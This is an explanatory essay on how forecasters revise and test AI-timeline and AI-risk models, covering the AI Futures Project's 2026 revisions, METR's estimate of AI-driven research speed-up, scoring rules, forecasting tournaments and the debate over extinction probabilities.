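Filtering is the right method for facts that are nearly certain. For instance, if no Automated Coder has arrived by mid-April 2027, a modeller can filter out the 5% of runs in the earlier simulation in which one arrived within eight months. The median arrival date in the remaining runs is slightly later than the original median.

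A modeller can also reweight runs to match a judgement. In August, as described earlier, Brendan Halstead lowered his model's probabilities of an Automated Coder. Matching his new probabilities means multiplying the weight of each run in which the Automated Coder arrives before 2030 by about 0.86, and nearly doubling the weight of each run in which it arrives after January 2035. Lifland and colleagues describe how he used his new distribution to reweight the runs and obtain dates for a later milestone. Every run contains dates for both milestones, so changing the forecast for one also changes the forecast for the other.

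### The revisions of 2026

The AI Futures Project's forecasts moved several times in a year, for a mixture of reasons. The model's first version, in December 2025, put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had. According to the AI Futures Project, this was largely because the new model assumed that AI would speed up research less before that point. The three updates of 2026 all moved the dates earlier:

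| Update | New data | Changed judgement | Changed structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | METR's revised set of tasks, and results for Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 | Shorter doubling time for the time horizon; Kokotajlo cuts the 80% horizon that an Automated Coder needs from three years to one | None |
| August | Anthropic's staff survey with an average uplift of 4; early results from a test of research taste | Each author's weights on three methods; Lifland raises two inputs for research taste | Uplift and revenue methods added; time to train new models; AI's present effect on the pace of research |
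| November | METR's assessment of Anthropic | AI is speeding up progress 1.7-fold | Runs filtered to match METR's estimate; other changes still under study |

The forecasts concern different milestones. The Automated Coder replaces software engineers. A Superhuman AI Researcher, or SAR, replaces researchers as well, because a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. Top-Expert-Dominating AI, or TED-AI, is better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The authors' medians were:

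| Forecaster and milestone | Start of 2026 | April | August | November |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Mid-2028 | November 2027 | – |
| Lifland, Automated Coder | Early 2032 | Mid-2030 | January 2030 | – |
| Kokotajlo, SAR | – | – | About the end of 2028 | 2027 |
| Lifland, SAR | – | – | About 2030 | 2027 |

Kokotajlo's forecast for the SAR moved at least a year earlier. Comparing his August date for the Automated Coder with his November date for the SAR would hide this change, because the two dates are nearly the same even though the SAR is much harder to build.

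In April, Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time of METR's time horizon from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his from 5.5 to 4.5. The AI Futures Project gives as its reasons METR's new task suite, the results for newer models and further analysis of the old data. Kokotajlo's other change, lowering the time horizon that an Automated Coder needs, was purely a judgement, made because Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

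That judgement cut the requirement to a third, which removes log₂ 3, or about 1.6, doublings. At 4 to 5.5 months per doubling, this saves roughly six to nine months, a third to a half of the 18 months or so by which Kokotajlo's median moved. The share is probably smaller in the full model, where later doublings can be faster. Opus 4.6 also influenced the forecast twice, through its measured horizon and through Kokotajlo's impression of it. This is justified if Opus 4.6 was more useful than its horizon implied, but if he was impressed by the same long tasks that METR had measured, he counted some of the evidence twice.

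The August dates are not strictly comparable with the earlier ones. Before August, the group's documentation implied that the forecasts allowed for non-technical slowdowns, such as government intervention, but some authors explicitly assumed there would be none. From August, all the forecasts assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Some of the change in the dates between April and August could therefore reflect this clarification instead of faster progress.

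### How a twofold acceleration became a date in 2027

METR estimates a twofold acceleration, about 80% of it due to AI, which gives the 1.74 calculated earlier. Applying the same method to the 1.9 that METR measured on Anthropic's capability index gives 1.67. Attributing 80% of the extra 0.9 to AI instead gives 1.72. The November update by Lifland and colleagues uses 1.7.

Under Kokotajlo's August inputs, a speed-up that large had less than a 4% chance, even though he already believed that AI doubled the speed of coding. Faster coding speeds up research as a whole by much less, because research also needs computing power.

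Suppose research output grows with the square root of labour and the square root of computing power, and that coding is half of the labour. The speed-up of progress is then the coding uplift raised to the power ¼. Kokotajlo's August medians imply a coding uplift of 2.5 by mid-November, which would speed up progress only 1.26-fold. Progress 1.7 times as fast would need a coding uplift of 1.7⁴, or 8.4. With the distributions used earlier to simulate the uplift model, about 2% of runs reach that uplift by mid-November. The shares given to labour, computing power and coding are invented, and the full model is more complicated, but the example shows how a forecaster can expect rapid automation of coding and still be surprised by METR's estimate.

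Keeping only the full model's runs that match the 1.7 speed-up gives a median SAR date of February 2027, three months after the update appeared. This filter also favors runs in which AI systems already have good research taste, since that is usually why a run reaches 1.7 by November. In the median surviving run, AI had matched a median human researcher's taste by September 2026. Such a run is already close to the SAR, and growing automation gets it there quickly.

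Some independent evidence supports such a high level of taste. In August, Halstead cited preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts, but only on tasks whose answers the testers could verify. If taste is lower on messier questions, the surviving runs are closer to the milestone than the real systems are.

A second condition was that AI was speeding up progress 1.2-fold in May 2026. This moves the dates later because it rules out runs in which the speed-up was much smaller in May and then rose sharply. The effect is easiest to see in the excess, which is the speed-up minus 1. An excess that grows from 0.2 in May to 0.7 in November doubles every 3.3 months, while one that starts at 0.1 doubles every 2.1 months. If those doubling times held, progress would reach five times its historical pace 8.4 and 5.4 months after November, respectively.

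The result is very sensitive to the figure for May. If the true speed-up was 1.3 instead of 1.2, the doubling time is 4.9 months rather than 3.3. Hardly any method can distinguish 1.2 from 1.3, so this condition should be soft as well.

Lifland and colleagues compared the filtered model with several simpler methods:

| Method | Date for the SAR | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Full model, filtered on 1.7 in November | February 2027 | METR's estimate is close to the truth |
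| Linear growth of research taste | July or September 2027, depending on whether it includes uncertainty in the inputs | Progress continues at its recent pace without accelerating further |
| Growth in research uplift per index point | July or December 2027 | The gain per point keeps rising at a steady rate |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 | The recent trend continues |
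| Toy model by Tom Davidson | Some time in 2027 | Better software alone can sustain runaway progress |
| Exponential growth of self-reported labour uplift | Mid-2028 | Staff report their uplift accurately |

According to the paper, the last method's forecast may be too slow because it ignores further automation, or too fast because people exaggerate. Davidson's model is useful only to someone who already accepts that software improvements can sustain themselves, which is one of the main points in dispute. Most of the other methods use self-reports or data from a single company, so their agreement on 2027 is weaker evidence than the number of methods suggests.

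The November post is still more informative than a single date, because it shows that the forecast does not depend entirely on the filter. A linear extrapolation with no further acceleration already gives 2027. The post forecasts a SAR during 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development, and it puts the chance of TED-AI arriving before 2028 at 35% to 65%.

The new estimate also reversed part of their August assessment. They thought then that reality was moving at 70% to 90% of the pace of *AI 2027*, and AI's speed-up of research was one of the measures furthest behind the scenario. In November they put the same measure five months ahead. Most of that change probably came from replacing their own estimate of the speed-up with METR's, rather than from AI progress during those three months.

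### When the data surprise the model

Reweighting can only change the weights of runs that the model has already produced. If the equations are wrong, the runs that happen to match the latest observation will gain weight even though they are wrong too. A modeller should therefore also compare the whole model with a rival model.

Suppose the main model has 90% of the modeller's confidence and gave a 4% chance to a report of 1.7 or more, while a rival with the other 10% gave it 30%. After the report,

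rival's weight = (0.10 × 0.30) / (0.10 × 0.30 + 0.90 × 0.04) = 45%

The modeller should now give the two models almost equal weight. The report counts against the main model because the rival gave it a higher probability. If both had given it 4%, the weights would not have changed. When a perfectly good model gives each of 25 outcomes a 4% probability, one of them will happen on average.

The size of this shift depends on the observation's error. The model's 4% was the probability that the true speed-up was at least 1.7. METR's figure is an uncertain estimate, so the model should assign a higher probability to an estimate of at least 1.7 than to a true speed-up that large. In the invented example used earlier to combine a prior with METR's figure, the probability of such an estimate is about 13%. If the same correction raises the rival's 30% to 37%, the rival ends up with 24% of the weight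 instead of 45%.

Lifland and colleagues looked for what had gone wrong in their model's inputs and equations but reached no firm conclusion. One possible cause is a change from December, when the group lengthened its forecasts partly by assuming that AI speeds up research only modestly before it can automate coding completely. If METR is right, that assumption was too cautious.

In August, Halstead had also mentioned that a rumoured backlog of gains from pretraining (the first and longest stage of training a language model) could make 2026 unusually fast. The model's data series did not represent this backlog precisely. If the backlog explains the acceleration, the acceleration would be temporary. But this does not fit well with METR's view that AI itself now causes most of the acceleration. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR argues that new staff, new data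 or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration but cannot explain why it has lasted so long.

The two explanations predict different things. If the excess keeps doubling every 3.3 months, AI will be speeding up progress about 3.5-fold by May 2027. If a backlog caused the surge, the pace should stay about the same or fall once companies have used it up. Both predictions could be written down now. In ETV Bharat, Sam McCandlish promised a report within weeks on Anthropic's own analysis of its speed, which will be an early but not independent check.

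Ajeya Cotra's 2020 Bio Anchors model shows why a modeller should check each input before rewriting the equations. The model estimated when AI developers could afford the computing power that human-level AI might need. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* recounts that when Tom Davidson added recursive self-improvement to the model in 2023, the median moved from 2053 to 2043, which still seems late. The retrospective finds that both versions were close on spending and the price of computing, but put algorithmic progress at 30% a year when it was about 200%. Over five years, that is a 3.7-fold improvement instead of a 243-fold one. A better estimate of that input would have helped more than adding recursive self-improvement did.

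A model revised to fit an observation can be tested only against later observations. If the modelers adjust their model until it produces 1.7 for November 2026, the fact that it produces 1.7 is no reason to trust it.

### Why some people updated less

The blogger thezvi puts the chance of a SAR in 2027 below 50%, though not far below, and worries that some people now expect full superintelligence that year. METR's assessment changed thezvi's forecast only slightly because it mostly confirmed what the companies had already said. Thezvi points out that the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 had estimated an acceleration of at least 1.5 six weeks earlier. On this view, forecasters who made a large update in November should have made several smaller ones before then.

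The group made three revisions in a row towards earlier dates, which is only weak evidence that it reacts too slowly. The complaint rests on a sound principle, that a forecaster who expects the next piece of evidence to bring a date forward should bring it forward now. Later revisions are then equally likely to go either way. But even so, three in a row will go the same way a quarter of the time, and the revision before these three went the other way.

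Another objection is that METR looked at only one company. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI, using a similar measure and publishing richer data than METR could, found only a small increase in its models' rate of progress. The magazine adds that the heavy spending that accompanied recent gains may not continue. One of METR's co-authors declined a job offer from Anthropic during the assessment, and METR acknowledges that some of its staff have close social ties to people at AI companies. METR takes no money from the companies, and its rules now require a researcher in that position to step aside. These connections are a reason to allow for more error in the estimate, but not to assume that it is too high.

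OpenAI's result should get more weight than the connections. A model of the industry should include both companies, which would lower the speed-up. In a model of whichever company is ahead, Anthropic's figure matters more, as long as Anthropic stays ahead. Running the filter once for each company would show how much the new date depends on this choice.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam objects that such forecasts rest on tidy benchmark tasks. He concludes that forecasters should work from the real-world data that now exists, such as OpenAI's figures on how slowly its agents' reliability is growing.

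A modeller can keep METR's estimate and add OpenAI's figures as a second observation with its own error. To fit both, a run would need to produce a large speed-up in research and slow growth in reliability on ordinary tasks. If many runs do, the two findings are compatible, perhaps because people check the agents' work. If hardly any do, the model is missing a distinction between tidy and messy work, and changing the inputs won't fix that.

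METR's assessment is also consistent with either view of the coming year. According to Infobae, its researchers changed their minds several times about possible obstacles to further progress, which is a good reason for a wide distribution around 2027, with substantial probability on later years. The November median of February 2027 should carry little weight by itself, because it comes from an unlikely part of a model that its authors believe contains an error.

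### A conditional forecast whose condition came true

Forecasters sometimes state in advance how a piece of evidence would change their forecasts. In a 2025 study, the Forecasting Research Institute asked specialists in biosecurity and biology to estimate the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. Their median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if an AI system could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting.

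Most of the specialists did not expect this before 2030, but tests reported with the study indicated that OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, had already done it.

The specialists' five-year error about when AI would pass the test complicates the obvious update, which is to replace 0.3% with 1.5%, because they may also be wrong about what passing means. In an invented example, a specialist was 70% sure that the test is a good guide to practical help with making a virus. If it is, the risk after a pass is 2% a year, and if it isn't, the risk stays at 0.3%. The weighted average is about 1.5%.

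Now suppose the specialist thought that AI had a 5% chance of passing by 2025 if the test is a good guide, and a 30% chance if it is a poor one, since a poor test is easier to pass. After the early pass, the chance that the test is a good guide falls from 70% to 28%, because

0.7 × 0.05 / (0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.30) = 0.28

The risk is then about 0.8% a year, above the original 0.3% but about half the stated conditional forecast. An early pass could also raise the risk, because governments and laboratories have had less time to prepare. The institute can find out which effect is larger by asking the same specialists again, now that they know the result.

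The specialists in the study also thought the risk would fall back to about 0.4% a year if governments required companies to screen orders for synthetic DNA and AI developers put strong safeguards on their models. So a modeller who enters the higher figure because o3 passed the test also has to check how far those protections are in place.

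## Testing inputs against outcomes, and the case against relying on them

However often modellers revise a forecast, they have to compare its inputs with what happened to learn whether those inputs were any good. This is practical for next year's benchmark scores but almost impossible for human extinction, and some critics conclude that governments should ignore probabilities of extinction.

### Scoring a probability

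A scoring rule turns a forecast and its outcome into a number. The most common rule is the Brier score:

score = (probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, the worst possible scores 1, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

In 2022, 169 domain experts and superforecasters took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which asked about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. One question was when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. AI systems reached that level in July 2025. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*, the superforecasters had given this outcome a probability of 2.3% and the experts 8.6%. Their scores are

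superforecasters: (0.023 − 1)² = 0.95

experts: (0.086 − 1)² = 0.84

Both scores are very bad, but even a forecaster who correctly gives events a 2.3% chance will score 0.95 on about one such question in 43, so judging a forecaster fairly requires many questions.

The Brier score also rewards honesty. A forecaster who believes an event has a 20% chance expects a score of 0.16 for reporting 20%, and a worse score of 0.17 for reporting 10% or 30%.

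With many forecasts, an analyst can also check calibration, as in the classical model. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 20% chance, about a fifth of them happen. Calibration isn't enough by itself. Someone who knows only that it rains on 30% of days can forecast a 30% chance every morning and be well calibrated, but those forecasts don't help anyone tell which days are more likely to be rainy.

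### Predicting data that the model has not seen

A modeller can also test a model on the past, for example by fitting it to data up to the end of 2024 and then predicting 2025. It is best to withhold the most recent data rather than a random selection. Filling a gap between two known points is much easier than forecasting, so a random selection would make the model look better than it is.

AI forecasting systems make this kind of test easier. The Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* describes how startups give their systems a snapshot of past data, change the instructions, and see how the forecast of a past event changes. People can't be tested this way because they can't forget what happened. The test is fair only if the underlying language model finished its training before the event.

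The simplest baseline to compare the result with is a trend. When the record was 1.5 hours, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to forecast the longest 80% time horizon that any AI system would reach by the end of 2026. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among members of the public. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours takes 1.2 doublings, or less than five months at one doubling every four months.

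A causal model that predicts no better than the trend may still be useful for comparing policies, but its users need a reason other than its forecasting accuracy to trust the causes it assumes.

### Correct dates from wrong inputs

The arrival date of an Automated Coder would be a poor test of the uplift model, because very different inputs can give the same date:

| | Kokotajlo's medians | An alternative |
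|---|---|---|
| Present uplift, *u* | 2 | 1.2 |
| Doubling time, *d* | 5 months | 3.2 months |
| Wait for an Automated Coder | 21 months | 21 months |
| Uplift after six months | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| Delay if a policy adds one month to every doubling | 4.2 months | 6.6 months |

If the Automated Coder arrived in May 2028, both sets of inputs would look right. But their estimates of the policy's effect differ by half, so a government that trusted the wrong set because it got the date right would misjudge the policy. Measuring uplift after six months could show which set is more accurate long before 2028. Modellers should therefore also publish and score predictions for intermediate quantities such as uplift.

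*AI 2027*'s self-grading first put progress in 2025 at about 65% of the predicted pace. By August 2026, it put overall progress at 70% to 90% of that pace. An event predicted for two years after publication would take 37 months at the first rate and 27 to 34 months at the second.

These averages combine quantities that were ahead of the scenario with others that were behind it. In the scenario, the largest AI company earns $38 billion a year by September 2026, whereas Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Uplift was lower than the scenario assumed. The AI Futures Project says its estimate for early 2025 was too high because it made the estimate before METR published its trial, in which AI slowed developers down. Its estimate for the end of 2025 was only about what the scenario had assumed for the start of that year. A forecast that is roughly right about capabilities but wrong about uplift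 is probably wrong about what drives progress.

The grades also depend on the quality of the measurements, so the group had to revise one grade after METR's assessment of Anthropic. A good grade for the story would not show that the separate timelines model, whose curve titotal criticised, is correct.

### The record on AI

By the time the Forecasting Research Institute published its results, it knew the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. On AI, both groups had given low probabilities to what happened:

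| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| AI's score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| AI's score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the mathematical olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Across all subjects, however, experts and superforecasters were almost equally accurate. Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, where the experts did worse. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50.

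A comparison group of educated members of the public did far worse, at the 3rd percentile of tournament participants. But individually, the participants failed to beat two simple rules, "nothing will change" and "the current trend will continue". Their median forecast was much more accurate than a typical individual's and may have beaten the no-change rule, though not the trend rule. The Forecasting Research Institute points out that the rules had an advantage, because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly.

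The institute wrote its questions years before it knew the answers, whereas Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, chose his comparisons afterwards and graded his own forecasts along with other people's. Looking back over 18 months, he finds that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress most, and that AI experts also underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months took six to 18 months.

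Some of the misses are large. Todd expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and most of the panel expected less. AI had reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. In late 2024, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though confirmation could take years.

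Todd counts three of his five formal forecasts as within his ranges and says the other two were much too slow. Two of those three, on time horizons and on AI companies' revenue, concern the end of 2026, so they could still fail. The five forecasts are also not fully independent tests, because a single judgement probably affected several of them. Todd explains that in early 2025 he was unsure whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, and often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one.

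"Almost everyone" is also too strong. In the AI Digest survey, the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. The same forecasters were 20 points too low on Cybench, a hacking benchmark. They forecast 60% on OSWorld, which tests simple computer tasks. Epoch AI judged this fairly close when it believed the result was 66.3%, but later corrected the result to 72.6%.

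Older evaluations of forecasts show how much the choice of questions matters. An analysis published by Open Philanthropy found that Metaculus forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated the growth of computing power, research publications and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked an earlier survey in which 352 AI researchers predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones, and concluded that the researchers had got the overall pace "just right". Todd himself notes that most forecasters correctly expected AI to have had no large effect on employment or GDP by now.

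Recent experience is therefore a reason to shift experts' forecasts of benchmark scores toward earlier dates, but not their forecasts of AI's economic effects or of the harm it will do.

### From near questions to rare events

In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the Forecasting Research Institute looks forward to identifying the most accurate members of its panel and seeing what else they believe. When it tried this with the tournament, the correlations between participants' short-run accuracy and their views on various risks to humanity by 2100 were all close to zero, so the record so far does not favour either the worried or the unworried. The test could have missed a weak relationship, because it had only 38 questions and the groups differed little in skill. Questions that resolve in 2030 will provide another test.

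The tournament's designers knew about the problem. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) warned that tournaments are poorly suited to this subject because feedback on accuracy is slow and good short-term proxies for the distant outcome are hard to find.

Data on smaller harms do not fill the gap. titotal's *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* considers fitting a trend to the deaths AI has caused so far. There are too few deaths for a good fit, and the trend would probably imply a tiny chance of extinction. It would also describe today's AI, whereas the worry is about systems nobody has built.

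Forecasting accuracy may not carry over from ordinary questions to conditional ones. In September 2026, an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, a contest on current events, for the first time. But Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Researchers expect gradual improvement, but in November 2026 they still thought AI was worse at such questions than top superforecasters. A modeller who uses an AI forecaster to fill in conditional probabilities therefore cannot rely on its contest results.

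### The argument against extinction probabilities

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor draw a stronger conclusion in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, a 2024 essay in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They reissued it in October 2026, arguing that current estimates are no more rigorous than the old ones. They argue that there are only three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic, and that all three fail for extinction caused by AI.

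One way to estimate a risk is to count similar cases. An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of comparable drivers, who form a reference class. For AI, people have suggested animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we can't infer from any of these whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

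A theory can make up for missing cases. Nobody has recorded an asteroid impact large enough to end civilisation, but scientists have observed thousands of small ones and can extrapolate from them, because physics relates the energy of an impact to how often such impacts happen and how much damage they do. No comparable theory covers technological progress and government.

The remaining reason to rely on a forecast is the forecaster's record. In the 2022 tournament, the middle half of AI experts' estimates of extinction by 2100 ran from 0.25% to 12%, while three-quarters of superforecasters said 1% or less. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that scores cannot show who is right. Suppose a forecaster is perfect except that she never goes below 1%. If an event has a one-in-a-million chance, her exaggeration adds only about 0.0001 to her Brier score for that event. On the olympiad question alone, experts'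 and superforecasters' scores differed by 0.12, as much as about 1,200 such exaggerations combined. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take around a trillion forecasts to detect her flaw with the Brier score if the events' true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

This figure depends heavily on mixing rare events with common ones. Suppose an analyst looks only at her 1% forecasts and finds 300 about unrelated events, none of which happened. If 1% were right, there would be only a 5% chance of that, so her exaggeration would already be visible. But nobody has 300 unrelated events that resemble human extinction, so the main obstacle is still the missing reference class.

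Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who think AI will change the world are more likely to study it, and people who worry about extinction may be more likely to take up forecasting. Narayanan and Kapoor leave aside possible biases in the other direction because they put the burden of proof on those who want to restrict other people's freedom. They think a government must be able to explain a restriction to the people it makes worse off.

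AI as Normal Technology does not object to forecasting in general. The essay supports forecasting AI milestones and economic effects, and its new preface mentions that Narayanan advises the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel.

### Replies, and where each side is right

*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, by a product manager at Metaculus, answers that everyone who takes a position on AI policy has a probability in mind, whether or not they state it. Narayanan and Kapoor claim that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, which is a judgement about a risk they call unmeasurable. A reader made a similar objection in a comment on the original essay.

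Stating probabilities as numbers also lets other people find contradictions that they couldn't find in a phrase like "very unlikely". The reply gives the example of a sceptic who puts the probability of extinction at one in a million and the probability of an AI-assisted cyberattack that shuts down the US power grid for a day at 1%. After such an attack, the sceptic would raise the probability of extinction to one in a thousand. These figures are inconsistent, because the path through the attack alone contributes 0.01 × 0.001, or one in 100,000, which is ten times the sceptic's total.

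Another reply is that models can compare policies even if their absolute results are unreliable. Jackson and colleagues argue that two models may disagree widely about yearly damage and still rank the same measures in the same order. If a catastrophe requires three steps, a safeguard that halves the probability of one step halves the overall risk, whether that risk was 10% or 0.01%.

Ranking measures this way works less well when they affect different routes to harm. Halving the risk from misuse helps more than halving the risk from accidents if those risks are 2% and 1%, but less if they are 0.1% and 0.4%. A ranking also cannot show whether the best measure is worth its price. A safeguard that costs $1 billion and halves the chance of a $1 trillion loss is worth buying only if that chance exceeds 0.2%. People who estimate the chance at 1% and 10% can agree to buy it, but someone who estimates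 it at 0.01% should refuse.

Narayanan and Kapoor are therefore right about burdensome restrictions whose justification depends on an extinction probability that nobody can test. Their argument is weak against a model of cybercrime or coding speed, whose inputs researchers can measure and score. It also doesn't count against measures that make sense across the whole range of estimates, which they recommend themselves. Anyone who has to decide does rely on implicit probabilities, but that gives no reason to believe any particular number.

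Another reader of the essay argued that policymakers need to estimate the effect of an intervention, but that it is unclear what "no intervention" means for AI, because companies make their products controllable in order to sell them. Better forecasting would not remove this difficulty. A single probability of extinction already includes guesses about what companies and governments will do. Anyone building a causal model at least has to state those guesses separately.

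### Support, opposition and ignorance

A single probability also doesn't show how much the expert knows. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, proposes asking experts for three numbers that add up to 1: the support for a catastrophe (C), the support for no catastrophe (N) and the expert's ignorance (I).

Imagine a die of which you have seen three faces, one with a star and two blank. The triplet for rolling a star is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. Lohn then calculates

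Belief = C = 1/6

Plausibility = C + I = 4/6

Probability = C / (C + N) = 1/3

An expert who says 25% could mean [0.25, 0.75, 0], and so claim to know everything relevant, or [0.001, 0.003, 0.996], and so claim to know almost nothing. The second triplet gives a policymaker a much stronger reason to pay for research.

Combining experts is harder. Suppose one gives a catastrophe 15% and another 20%, and neither admits any ignorance. Multiplying their numbers gives 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03 for agreement on catastrophe and 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68 for agreement on no catastrophe. The remaining 0.29 is conflict. Two standard rules treat it differently:

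| Rule | What happens to the conflict | Combined triplet |
|---|---|---|
| Yager's | It becomes ignorance | [0.03, 0.68, 0.29] |
| Dempster's | The analyst removes it and scales up the rest | [0.042, 0.958, 0] |

If the experts' remaining 85% and 80% were ignorance rather than opposition, both rules would give a Belief of 32%. The same answers of 15% and 20% can therefore produce a Belief of 3% or 32%, depending on whether the remainder is opposition or ignorance, which surveys rarely ask.

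Sharp conflict between experts can produce absurd results. Suppose two experts are asked what caused an AI disaster. One is 99% sure it was sabotage, the other is 99% sure it was a software fault, and each gives 1% to operator error. Dempster's rule concludes that operator error is certain, because it is the only cause both experts consider possible. Yager's rule gives operator error 0.01% and assigns the remaining 99.99% to ignorance, which is safer but hardly informative. Lohn acknowledges that such paradoxes are an important shortcoming and that no rule is always best. Both rules also assume that the experts have independent evidence, but experts who have read the same papers rarely do.

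Triplets are more useful for questioning experts than for calculating with their answers. A modeller can ask each expert how strong the evidence is on each side, then run the model separately for each expert. In a chain of two independent steps that both have the triplet [0.2, 0.5, 0.3], Belief gives 4% and Plausibility gives 25%. The gap shows how much the result depends on what the expert doesn't know. But triplets don't resolve Narayanan and Kapoor's objection. Lohn calls both Belief and probability "attempts to quantify the unknowable", and analysts have had less practice with Belief than with probability.

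### What specialists consider unvalidated

The September 2026 workshop paper by Jackson and colleagues draws on a meeting of 22 specialists in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance, who considered validation one of the least developed parts of the field. The catastrophes that AI risk models describe have not happened, so modellers cannot check their models against past events as an insurer can check a flood model against flood records.

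Even cybercrime offers only weak tests, because of the poor incident records described earlier. Baseline data on attacks without AI will also become scarce as criminals use it routinely. Trials with recruited participants may then be the only way to measure the difference AI makes.

Jackson and colleagues identify several common practices that nobody has shown to be reliable:

- **Language models as experts.** Their estimates can be consistent and plausible, but there is no evidence yet that they are accurate.
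- **Superforecasters on technical steps.** Nobody knows whether they can judge how much an AI capability helps with one stage of a cyberattack.
- **Unrelated inputs.** Most models assume independence, although an AI system that is good at writing malware is probably also good at helping it avoid detection.
- **Coverage.** A model of a few selected scenarios may give only a lower limit on the total risk. That can be enough to compare safeguards, but not to declare a system safe.

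Modellers can already run some partial tests, such as checking whether the ranking of the most important inputs stays the same when different experts supply the numbers. A stable ranking shows that the model is coherent, though it can still be wrong. Trials are better evidence if the modeller compares each result with the model's prediction before using that result to update the model.

The paper also recommends revising a model when something important changes rather than on fixed dates. Several of its authors developed the two modelling methods it compares. This makes their admissions about validation more credible, but it is also a reason to be somewhat cautious about their view that the field needs more models.

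### Questions to ask about a published model

1. Which inputs did somebody measure, which did somebody guess, and does the model's documentation give the evidence for each?
2. Has the model predicted anything that its authors did not already know, and did it do better than a simple trend?
3. What does it predict for the next year, including quantities along the way such as uplift?
4. Who chose the test questions, when did they choose them, and who graded the answers?
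5. Do the inputs vary together in the simulation, and if not, why not?
6. Is the result a lower limit, a central estimate or an upper limit?
7. Would the recommended decision change if the true risk were ten times higher or lower?
8. What evidence would make the authors revise the model, and who outside the team can check it?
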